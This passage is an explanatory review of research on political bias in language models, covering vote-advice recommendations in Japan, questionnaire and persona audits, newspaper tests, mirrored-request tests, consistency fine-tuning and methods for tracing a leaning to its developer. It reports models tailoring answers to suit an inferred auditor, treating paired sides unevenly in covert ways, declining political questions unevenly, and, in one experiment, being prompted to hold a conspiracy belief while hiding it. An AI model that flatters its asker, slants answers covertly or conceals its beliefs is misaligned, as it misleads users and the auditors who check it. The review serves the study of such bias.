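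The voter's stated opinion affected the models' recommendations far more than who the voter was. On issues such as defence spending and an espionage law, left-leaning opinions made all five models much more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, although at least one other party held the same position on each issue. For example, opposing a change to Japan's pacifist constitution raised the party's share of recommendations by 37 to 98 percentage points. The largest increases were in xAI's two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, which is hard to explain by Musk's politics. When a profile contained no opinion, the models did not uniformly favour the left, and three of the five chose the conservative Liberal Democratic Party more than 40 per cent of the time.

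Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources AI systems could access. The Communist Party runs a free website and a newspaper, *Akahata*, that AI systems can read without restriction, while major Japanese news organisations block AI crawlers. The party's site was among the most cited, and some models labelled party pages as news media. The label is understandable for *Akahata*, which looks like an ordinary newspaper and publishes signed editorials.

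Their results support only part of this explanation. Newspapers were the main source in 48 per cent of answers from the version of Grok that searched only the web, and in 13 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's. If a lack of independent journalism caused the recommendations, Grok should have recommended the Communists less often than GPT-5 Mini. But opposition to changing the constitution raised the Communist share of Grok's recommendations by 97 points, against 66 for GPT-5 Mini. The paper acknowledges that the citations don't explain the differences between models.

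The researchers also repeated the experiment in March with search turned off. The Communist effect weakened substantially in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, so search probably contributed to it in those two models. The effect was as strong or stronger without search in GPT-4o Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Among newer models, left-leaning opinions raised the Communist share by 56 points with search and 60 without in GPT-5.4, and by 43 points with search and 42 without in Claude Opus 4.6.

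These models must therefore have learned most of the association in training. The party's open website could still be the source, since developers' crawlers could have collected it for pretraining, but the experiment doesn't test that. Repeating the experiment with the party's site removed from the search results would measure how much the site contributes when the models answer.

The clearest evidence about a single source comes from the two versions of Grok, which used the same model but differed in whether they searched only the web or X as well. Adding X raised the share of Reiwa, a radical left party, by 1.9 points and lowered the Liberal Democrats' share by 1.4 points and the Communists' by 1.0. So searching X does not in itself push a model to the right, and its effect in another country may depend on who posts there.

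GPT-5 Mini also declined to recommend a party to 21 per cent of voters with right-leaning opinions, compared with 16 per cent of those with left-leaning ones. The rate was 38 per cent for voters who opposed admitting more foreign workers.

News organisations have a legitimate reason to protect their copyright, but by blocking AI systems they may leave more influence to political parties, which want everyone to read their material. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* lists the study's recommendations, including that election commissions publish the parties' positions in a form that machines can read and compare. That could help a model that relies on what it finds by searching, but it would do less for one that recommends the Communists with search turned off, unless the developer also made the model consult those positions before answering.

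## Measuring a model's political leaning

Convovo found that Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers when it had to name a candidate. A few months earlier, the *Washington Post* had found that Grok 4.3 gave purely left-leaning arguments slightly more often than purely right-leaning ones. xAI may have changed the model between the tests, but the tests also measured different things. Researchers mostly use four kinds of measure.

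| Measure | What the tester does | What counts as a leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice questionnaire | Makes the model agree or disagree with fixed statements | Its choices match one side's more often |
| Short open answers | Asks political questions and marks whose arguments appear | Answers give one side's arguments alone, and usually the same side's |
| Users' perceptions | Shows the answers to people from different parties | People think the answers favour one side |
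| Mirrored requests | Sends pairs of requests that differ only in which side they favour | One side gets better help or kinder wording |

A model can show a political leaning on one measure and not on another. For example, a model that opposes rent control whenever it has to choose a side may still write equally good essays arguing for tenants and for landlords. The measures apply different standards of neutrality, drawn from the four set out earlier, and none of them tests whether the answers are true.

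### Forced-choice questionnaires

The Political Compass, which Feng and colleagues used to score RoBERTa, offers four answers to each of its 62 statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the test to language models and found that ten used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

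They then showed the statements and options to ten models without telling them to choose. Five of the models picked an option for at most one of the 62 statements, and even the model that picked most often failed to do so about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides. Only six were refusals. A tester who wants a score therefore has to make the model choose when it often wouldn't, and the score describes its behaviour under that pressure.

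Results also depend on how a model is pressed to choose an answer. Röttger and colleagues tried increasingly forceful instructions to pick an option, ending with a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. One Mistral model obeyed every version, while the two GPT-4 models almost never picked an option. Small changes in wording also moved the scores. When the researchers asked Mistral how it "perceives" a statement, instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved further left, from −3.6 to −6.0. Differences between wordings were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. But the two models tested this way stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under every wording, so the direction of the leaning was more reliable than its size.

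Finally, the researchers asked the same two models, Mistral and GPT-3.5, for opinion pieces and blog posts about the statements. The prompts still required a clear stance, but the models could use their own words. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement. About two-thirds of the changes that affected the economic score moved it to the right.

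One possible reason is that the models tended to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, as some human respondents do. Their scores would then depend partly on how many of the statements expressed each side's views.

All these models are obsolete, but the problem persists with newer ones. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-text scores for seven newer models and found a moderate correlation of 0.58. The two formats put a model on the same side of the political scale in 70.6 per cent of matched cases. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a study of 66 models, also concludes that the measured bias depends on the instrument.

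A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models answered three well-known questionnaires, then answered the most partisan questions again as the asker's identity was varied. The paper argues that audit scores partly reflect models adjusting their answers to suit the asker. If so, a model that tells each user what they want to hear may score as left-leaning because it infers that the typical auditor is left-leaning.

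### How far a persona moves the score

A questionnaire can also show how far instructions change a model's answers. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (May 2026), Bućan, Sočec and colleagues gave a similar test of 70 statements to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They tested each model ten times without a persona and ten times with each of 12 personas written into the system prompt, such as a revolutionary economic leftist or a hardline social authoritarian. This produced 63,700 answers.

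The persona accounted for about 88 per cent of the variance (the spread of scores around their average) on the economic scale and 93 per cent on the social scale. Differences between models accounted for only 2.5 and 0.7 per cent, respectively.

These percentages depend on how extreme the personas are. Suppose model A scores 90 with a left-wing persona and 10 with a right-wing one, while model B scores 94 and 14. B is four points further left with either persona, but the persona explains 99.75 per cent of the variance. With milder personas, A might score 52 and 48, and B 56 and 52. B is still four points further left, but the choice of model now explains half of the variance.

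Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the personas' share is high partly because of the study's design. They consider the models' small share a real finding, because a model that refused to adopt the personas would have stood out. That is true, but extreme personas also shrink the models' share, as in the example. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire instead. Bućan and colleagues report that the choice of model explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in that audit. The two results are compatible because models differ consistently from one another by default, but nearly all of them change their answers when told what to believe.

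Bućan and colleagues conclude that a model's default political leaning barely matters, because whoever writes the system prompt can change it. That gives companies a good reason to check how their own instructions affect a model. But most people who use a chatbot never give it a persona, so they see its default answers.

A score near the middle can be misread, because it can come from a model that rarely takes a position or from one whose left-wing and right-wing positions cancel out. In their data, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max chose the neutral option 81.6 per cent of the time when given no persona, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose it only 6.4 per cent of the time.

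The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models by 52 points on average, and its left-wing counterpart moved them by 38. This doesn't necessarily mean that models are easier to push to the right, because six of the seven started on the left and had further to go in that direction. The left-wing persona brought the models closer to its end of the economic scale, to within 8 points on average, compared with 11 for the right-wing one.

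Questionnaires also reveal little about how a model performs other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified 19.2 per cent of "Far Left" content but only 2.0 per cent of "Far Right" content.

### Thirty words on each question

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes how the *Washington Post* tested six models in June 2026 with questions that political scientists had designed to resemble what people might ask a chatbot. The newspaper sent each question through an API, with instructions to answer in no more than 30 words, at about a 14-year-old's reading level, and not in the first person. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite reports the percentages,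 and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the model versions.

| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab, Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

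GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care.

Grok gave both sides in only 27 per cent of its answers, less often than Claude or Arya, so a user who asks it one question will usually hear one side. Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced", which is correct if an answer from the left offsets one from the right. The evidence that Grok leans left overall is weak. The percentages fit a set of 30 questions, of which Grok would have answered 12 from the left alone and 10 from the right alone. If a coin toss had decided the side of each of those 22 answers, a split at least that uneven would occur about 83 per cent of the time.

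An Anthropic spokesman objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use the company's products, and that Claude normally has more space for context. The 30-word limit probably did make the answers more one-sided, but it didn't force them to be, since Gemini still fitted in both sides nearly every time. The test may actually show which argument a model keeps when it has little room.

Google said it couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers from Gemini, and OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the *Post* asked every question five times and the shares stayed relatively stable. A language model marked the repeats, and its marks matched the reporter's in 98 per cent of cases. The companies may have used different settings, or tested their own apps instead of the API.

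The marking scheme assumes that every question has a left and a right answer that both deserve consideration. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the military to conquer territory for resources, and this counted as balance under the scheme. The Decoder objects that on some topics, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. This objection is strongest when the answer depends on a fact, but it doesn't justify one-sided answers about the electoral college.

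### What users perceive as slanted

The *Post* took its questions from the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who had asked the public instead of a reporter to judge the models' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymised answers, making 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 topics. Because the participants didn't know which company's model had written an answer, the company's reputation couldn't directly influence their judgments.

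Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that participants perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. This agreement between the parties is the most persuasive part of the study, because a slant seen only by Republicans could have been due to their own distance from a neutral answer.

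OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as that of Google's. xAI's came second, although Musk was already promoting Grok as an alternative to left-leaning chatbots. Participants saw the models from Google and DeepSeek as close to neutral on average. A year later, DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 per cent of its answers to the *Post*. DeepSeek had released new models by then, and the newspaper asked for shorter answers, so the two tests don't show whether the political leaning of DeepSeek's models changed.

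Participants saw one answer about the death penalty, from an Alibaba model, as left-leaning. It said that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter murder. When the researchers told models to be neutral, participants found the answers less slanted and trusted them more.

Perception is a reasonable measure when the question is about values and the developer wants people from both parties to feel they got a fair hearing. It works badly for facts. If half the public rejected a well-established finding, a model that stated it plainly would look slanted, and its developer could improve the score by making the answer vaguer. Hall acknowledges that some matters of fact or principle may need to outweigh perceptions. Participants in this study also rated answers that somebody else had requested, and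 people may judge an answer differently when they need it for something.

### Mirrored requests

With mirrored requests, the tester doesn't have to decide what a neutral answer would be. In Anthropic's public test of this kind, a grader checks whether the model treats the two requests in each pair alike. The model can pass by helping both sides or, if the requests are unacceptable, by declining both.

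Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this test on several companies' models in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Most of the researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model treated alike, how often it refused, and how often it added counterarguments or hedging when asked for one side's case.

| Model | Even-handed | Refused | Added opposing views |
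|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided model in the *Post*'s test, but here it matched Claude and nearly matched Gemini. Grok had similar numbers of left-only and right-only answers in the newspaper's test, but treated only 53 per cent of these pairs alike. The results don't conflict, because a model may argue the left's case when a question doesn't specify a side, yet write a good speech for either side on request. Such a model will do well on mirrored requests, which matter most to people who use a chatbot to write. The short answers are better evidence of what a model tells people who ask open questions. The even-handedness score doesn't show which side Grok treated better.

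The same method works outside American politics. *Poli-Bias* (2026) reports a test of seven open-weight models with 5,600 pairs of prompts in which different countries commit legally equivalent acts. A tester could ask, for example, whether one country's blockade of another was lawful, then swap the names. All seven models treated countries in tension or active conflict more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Part of the difference arose because models refused a question or rejected its premise for one country but not the other.

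### Covert asymmetry

Two answers can both be helpful and still leave readers with different impressions. Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and then Islam. It gave a ten-part critique of Christianity, covering abuse, colonialism and "moral hypocrisy". For Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack", criticised certain laws and extremist movements, and added that many Muslims reject them. Either answer might seem reasonable alone. The researchers call such differences covert political bias and group 38 techniques for producing it into seven categories:

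- information selection, such as listing only a policy's costs;
- framing and emphasis, such as calling an inheritance tax a "death tax";
- slanted language, such as writing that one side "noted" something and the other "claimed" it;
- agency and causality, such as "mistakes were made" in place of naming who made them;
- sourcing and authority, such as calling one commentator respected and another partisan;
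- rhetorical deflection, such as meeting a criticism by pointing to the other side's faults;
- epistemic double standards, such as demanding strong evidence only for unwelcome claims.

The test uses 50 pairs of counterparts, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. For each pair, the model has to say how good, bad, right and wrong each member is. Each question has five wordings, which makes 1,000 paired queries. Another language model then gives two scores.

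Sentiment Consistency measures whether the two answers use similar rhetoric. The judge reads them together and rates the difference as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. The scores were 38.0 per cent for GPT-5.5, 39.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, 40.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25.2 per cent for Grok 4.3. The older Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4 per cent, the highest of the seven commercial models in the main comparison.

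Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency measures how helpful a model is, not whether it helps each side equally. The judge marks each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful, and the score is the average over all answers. If these marks are worth 0, 50 and 100 per cent, a model that fully helps one side and never helps the other scores 50, the same as a model that half-helps everybody. Any unequal treatment therefore has to show up in the other measure, Sentiment Consistency. Helpfulness Consistency is still useful, because a model could otherwise get a high Sentiment Consistency score by giving everyone the same cautious non-answer.

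The method also assumes that the counterparts deserve similar treatment. This is plausible for Stephen Colbert and Sean Hannity, but another pair matches Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who has denied the Holocaust. An accurate description of each man's faults could well be harsher on one of them. A low score on a single pair is therefore weak evidence of bias, but a model whose answers favor the left-wing member of nearly every pair is harder to defend.

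### Training for consistency

Phan and colleagues also tried to remove the asymmetry by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. They used about 500 prompts for each of two goals. Half the prompts asked how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, and more helpful answers received a higher reward.

The other half had the form "Tell me about" followed by a controversial topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin. A judge placed the new answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5 and also rated its helpfulness. The reward was a balance score multiplied by a helpfulness score. The balance score was 4 at the midpoint, 2 for a slight slant and 1 for a strong one. The helpfulness score was 3 for a helpful answer, 1 for an evasive one and 0 for a broken one. A balanced and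 helpful answer therefore earned 12, a balanced but evasive one 4, and a helpful one with a strong slant 3.

After training, the model's Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1, both higher than for any commercial model the researchers tested. GPT-5.5 did the scoring and a different model was the judge in training, so the gains didn't simply come from fitting the training judge's preferences. On Anthropic's paired requests, which are worded differently from the training prompts, the model treated 98 per cent of pairs alike, up from 82 per cent before training.

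Instructions alone had less effect. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, the model's Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3 to 50.8 per cent, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3 to 52.4.

Training removed most of the asymmetry from the model's wording, but the model still leaned well to the left when it had to choose between policies. The researchers had it choose between pairs of policies and placed it on a scale where Bernie Sanders scores −11.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. Its score moved from −8.1 before training to −5.0 after, the same as Claude Opus 4.7. Grok 4.3 scored +3.0.

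The method's main weakness is its definition of balance. The training rewards the midpoint between two answers that Gemini wrote, so if one answer is more slanted, the midpoint shifts toward it. The researchers checked for this and found Gemini's pairs usable 97.6 per cent of the time. Facts on which both answers agree should survive the training. But where the answers disagree about a fact, the midpoint earns the highest reward even if one answer is right. A developer using this method would need a separate accuracy test and would have to keep settled questions out of the training prompts.

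### Developers that grade themselves

Anthropic told the *Post* that it tests extensively for bias before every model launch. OpenAI's test scores individual answers on five kinds of bias. According to Bućan and colleagues, these include refusing political questions, covering one side more fully and escalating the user's emotions. Phan and colleagues note that the test doesn't compare how helpful a model is across paired requests. A model could therefore write consistently better essays for one side without any single essay looking biased.

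How a developer reports its results matters as much as the test. OpenAI's figure of under 0.01 per cent, for instance, is a share of all ChatGPT responses. If one response in 1,000 concerned a contested political question, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 10 per cent of the political ones.

A developer that grades its own model chooses the questions, the standard and often the model that does the grading. It can also keep adjusting its model until the model passes. Even an honest developer can get a misleading result, because if its staff and the grading model share a blind spot, the test will miss the same slant that the training did.

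Phan and colleagues had four language models grade the same answers, which gives some evidence on whether a grader favours its own developer. On the average of the two scores, GPT-5.5 ranked first of six commercial models when it was the judge and fourth under each of the other three judges. Its lead was only 0.2 points, however, and Claude Opus 4.7 came last when Claude was the judge, so graders don't always favour their own developer. The trained model ranked first under every judge, but the order of the commercial models changed, although the paper describes the ranking as the same throughout.

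Because Anthropic's paired requests are public, critics can run them with a grader they choose. But any developer can train on them and get a high score without making its model more even-handed in general. An outside tester can guard against this by keeping some pairs secret and replacing them regularly.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Small tests can easily miss a real leaning. Suppose a judge compares a model's answers to mirrored requests and decides which side got the better answer in each pair, leaving out ties. A model with no leaning would favour the left in half of the pairs, and the tester wants to detect one that favours it in 55 per cent.

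With *n* pairs, chance alone makes the observed share vary around 50 per cent with a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. At the usual 5 per cent level, the tester reports a leaning only if the share is more than 1.96 standard errors away from one half. For a model whose true share is 0.55, the standard error is 0.497/√*n*. To catch such a model 80 per cent of the time (known as 80 per cent power), its true share has to lie 0.84 of these standard errors beyond the cut-off. So

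0.05 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.497) / √*n*,

which gives √*n* ≈ 28 and *n* ≈ 780.

With 100 pairs, the tester would detect this leaning about 17 per cent of the time, so a finding of "no significant bias" would be weak evidence that the model is neutral. Reliably detecting a 60-to-40 tilt takes about 195 pairs. With 30 comparisons, roughly the number of questions in the *Post*'s test, a tester can reliably detect only a tilt of about 75 to 25 or more. GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer, which is well above that threshold. Grok's split of 12 to 10 is too small for a test of this size to detect reliably.

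Ties increase the number of pairs needed. If the judge can't choose between the answers in half of the pairs, the tester needs about 1,560 pairs to get 780 untied comparisons.

The calculation also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but reworded versions of the same question are not. Phan and colleagues' 1,000 paired queries cover 50 pairs of topics, with 20 queries for each. If results within a topic have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 queries carry about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or 208, independent ones. A tester with a fixed budget will therefore usually learn more from adding topics than from adding queries on the same topics.

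## Tracing a leaning to the developer

If a test with enough comparisons shows that a chatbot writes better essays for the left than for the right, the cause is still unknown. The developer may have wanted this result, or caused it by accident, for instance by hiring raters who mostly shared one outlook. It may also have done only what its competitors did. Finding the cause requires the kind of controlled experiment described earlier. Showing that the developer wanted the result also requires evidence of intent, such as the instructions it gave its staff.

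### Rival explanations

A Chinese company's chatbot, asked in Chinese about a Hong Kong democracy activist, might describe him as a troublemaker. Such a leaning has several possible explanations, though many readers would conclude that the company trained the chatbot to answer this way. The table lists the main explanations and what a tester would expect to find if each were true.

| Explanation | What a tester would expect | The developer's part |
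|---|---|---|
| Shared web text | Most companies' models lean the same way, and their base models already do | It used much the same text as everyone else |
| Language | One model's answers change with the language, and other companies' models change in the same direction | It collected the text in that language |
| Law | The leaning covers the subjects the law covers, and begins when the law does | It complied, perhaps reluctantly |
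| Raters | The leaning appears or grows during fine-tuning and matches the raters' opinions | It chose the raters and wrote their guidelines |
| Question format | The leaning shrinks or reverses when the tester rewords the question or allows a free answer | None |
| The evidence | Models from rival companies agree, and the answers match a key that both sides accept | It trained an accurate model |
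| The developer's own views | The model differs from its rivals on subjects the developer cares about, in the direction of the developer's opinions | It wanted the result, or didn't notice its own assumptions |

The language of the question, the law, the raters and the company's own views could each explain the answer about the activist equally well. Asking again in English would help narrow these down. If the answer is just as hostile, the language of the question isn't the main reason. Pan and Xu used the same reasoning about refusals. If the company sells a version abroad that describes the activist fairly, the law becomes a better explanation than the company's own views, although the company might also be telling foreign customers what they want to hear.

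Several explanations can be true at once, because Chinese law affects both what people publish in Chinese and what companies may let a model write.

### How 19 models describe political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) compared how 19 models described public figures, without asking the models for their opinions. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politicians, activists, writers and other public figures, in those of the six official United Nations languages that it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They also labelled the figures using 61 kinds of political tag, such as support for or opposition to the European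 Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

According to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Western models generally described people associated with human rights and inclusivity more positively, while Chinese models did the same for people associated with state stability and economic control. The differences were clearest between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more positively, and the Chinese models favored Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

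That comparison changes the language and the developer's country at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. Language clearly affects the ratings, because the same models gave different ratings in different languages. The regional averages don't fully remove this effect, because each model answered only in languages it supports, and a region's average therefore depends partly on which languages those are. Two of the 19 models came from Arab countries and three from Russia, which is too few to distinguish a regional pattern from one company's influence.

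The researchers also found differences between models from the same country. Gemini described people associated with progressive values more favourably than Grok did, while Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. This matches the two companies' reputations, but the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's, and few people would group the companies' politics that way. If the five companies were ordered at random, xAI would be at the conservative end one time in five. The Grok model tested was Grok 1.5, an early version that xAI had replaced long before its prompt edits of 2025.

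Another weakness is that each model rated its own descriptions. If Gemini and Grok wrote the same paragraph about an environmental activist, but Gemini rated it as more admiring, the study would record a difference in how they describe activists. Having a single outside rater score all the descriptions would show how much of the difference is in the text that users see.

Buyl and colleagues write that they "did not aim to identify the causes" of the differences, because developers disclose too little about how they build their models. They think both design choices and the text available in each language contribute, but design choices include which web pages to collect. A company that collected Chinese pages without any political aim could produce the same ratings as one that chose them to please officials. Tijl De Bie, a co-author, told Dolan that the models' views align "fairly strikingly"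 with what people commonly perceive to be their creators' views. He was comparing the models with their creators' reputations, which may come partly from the chatbots' answers.

### Where Grok agrees with its rivals

A smaller study found almost no difference between developers' models. Dolan (2025), in *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding*, describes a preprint by Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia. Rayner gave Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's chat model five pairs of incompatible statements, such as that the Earth is 6,000 years old and that it is about 4.5 billion years old. Each model had to argue that each statement was true, argue that it was false, or decline.

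None of the models declined to answer, and all five gave the same verdict on nine of the ten statements. The exception was a claim that life arises quickly on planets like Earth, which scientists haven't settled. Grok argued that human emissions are warming the planet and that Donald Trump is a "chronic liar".

The two studies are compatible, because a model can give the correct age of the Earth and still describe trade unionists unfavorably. Rayner asked mostly about settled facts and told each model to act as an "evidence-focused assistant". Buyl and colleagues measured how favorably models described people, without asking for a judgment.

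Rayner's result also can't rule out that Grok is influenced by its owner. As the example of models A and B showed, only questions on which the developer is wrong can reveal whether a model copies its developer. Musk accepts that carbon emissions warm the planet, so Grok would call climate change real whether it followed the evidence or Musk. The statements about Trump are more informative because Musk spent heavily to get him elected in 2024, but less so because the two had quarrelled publicly by the time of the test. The ten verdicts also amount to only about five separate judgments, since a model that accepts one statement in a pair should reject the other.

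Agreement among rival companies' models also has several possible causes. The evidence may be clear, or the models may have learned from the same web pages. Hagendorff's argument about honesty and harmlessness suggests a third cause, that all these companies fine-tune for similar goals. Agreement on well-known claims may not extend to obscure ones. In Scarso and colleagues' study, all the models agreed on textbook biology, and Grok's fast versions differed from the rest only on a fringe claim that began with accurate science.

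### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

Both studies compare models from different companies. This design is the easiest to run but the weakest for identifying causes. Stronger designs hold more of the system constant.

1. Comparison across developers shows that models differ. The companies' data, raters, laws and prompts all differ as well, so any of these could be the reason.
2. Comparison of successive versions keeps the company the same, and usually its home country and laws. A change soon after an owner's complaint suggests a cause, but a new version may differ from the old one in data, fine-tuning and prompt.
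3. Comparison of a base model with its tuned version keeps the pretraining the same. It can show at which stage a leaning appears, though not which part of the fine-tuning produced it.
4. Swapping prompts keeps the weights the same, as the *New York Times* did with Grok. It establishes what the prompt does, provided no hidden text changes too.
5. Controlled retraining changes one ingredient of the training and keeps the rest. It establishes what that ingredient does in that model.

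Even the strongest of these designs can measure an effect but can't show that anyone intended it. Practical details can also distort the results of the simplest design. Scarso and colleagues first tried accessing the models through a service that resells access to many of them, but stopped because some scores differed by up to 10 points from those they got by connecting to the developers directly. A tester who reached one company's model directly and another's through the reseller could have mistaken that gap for a difference in outlook.

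### Detecting a change from outside

Comparing versions requires knowing when a model has changed, and companies don't always announce changes. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that needs only the model's answers. The tester asks a few general questions on a subject many times, then repeats this at a later date. A second program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tester measures how similar the two batches' averages are. To see how much the averages would differ by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the answers to each question between the batches and measures again. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give averages at least as dissimilar as the real ones, the test reports a change.

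In an experiment based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the test flagged all 37 cases in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it hadn't. To make the change subtle in another experiment, the researchers gave other models prompts that made them believe a conspiracy theory but told them not to mention it, then asked about politics in general. The test caught at least 61 of 62 cases for each of three models.

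The test can detect that a model's answers have changed, but somebody still has to read them to find out how. A harmless edit that made a chatbot friendlier could trigger a positive result. At a 5 per cent threshold, a tester who ran the test every day on an unchanged model would get about 18 false alarms a year. And because the test compares a model with its own past, it can't detect a leaning that was there from the beginning.

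A real change in how a model treats a subject may not come from a decision about that subject. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat refused to rate the fringe claim in Scarso and colleagues' study in 6 of 20 runs in November 2025. Its successor never refused and gave the claim a higher average score. Someone at OpenAI may have chosen this change, or it may be a side effect of training the model to refuse less often in general.

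### Before and after fine-tuning

Researchers with access to a base model can look for the stage at which a leaning appears. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this with seven small open models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They wrote scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down another's military aircraft in its airspace, and the two disagree about whether the pilot got lost. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. The researchers rotated eight countries through the roles and swapped the order of the names.

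The results are log-odds. A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and −1 means the same odds against it. These are the Chinese models' scores in English.

| Developer and model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan, Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Zhipu, GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| 01.AI, Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 |

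Qwen went from no clear preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China, and all three Western ones moved away from it, so six of the seven moved in the direction one might expect from the developer's country. Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias originates in fine-tuning.

The evidence for the general pattern is thin. Six of the seven models moved in the expected direction, but if each had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight. Two of the six are also doubtful. GLM's published base model behaved so unlike the others that the researchers suspect it had already had some fine-tuning, and Mistral's base model gave almost no probability to either of the permitted answers. Without those two, four of five models moved in the expected direction, and a split at least that uneven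 would occur by chance three times in eight. A second test, which takes the size of the shifts into account, does give a statistically significant result when all seven models are included.

The phrase "the developer's side" is also imprecise. After fine-tuning, the French model Mistral favoured France only when the researchers asked in French, and disfavoured it when they asked in English.

Even Qwen's result depends on the format. When the researchers let the models explain their reasoning before choosing, Qwen chose China barely more often than it chose the other country, although the underlying probabilities still leaned somewhat towards China. A user who read Qwen's written answers would have seen much less bias than the score of +2.91 suggests.

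Base models are also hard to question. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the base versions of Llama and OLMo didn't reply "yes" or "no" to direct questions, so the researchers used example answers to test them. They found that fine-tuning had a small or moderate effect on most political questions but reversed the leaning on a few. A neutral score may therefore mean that a base model has no preference, or that it has one the test didn't detect. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule out the second possibility.

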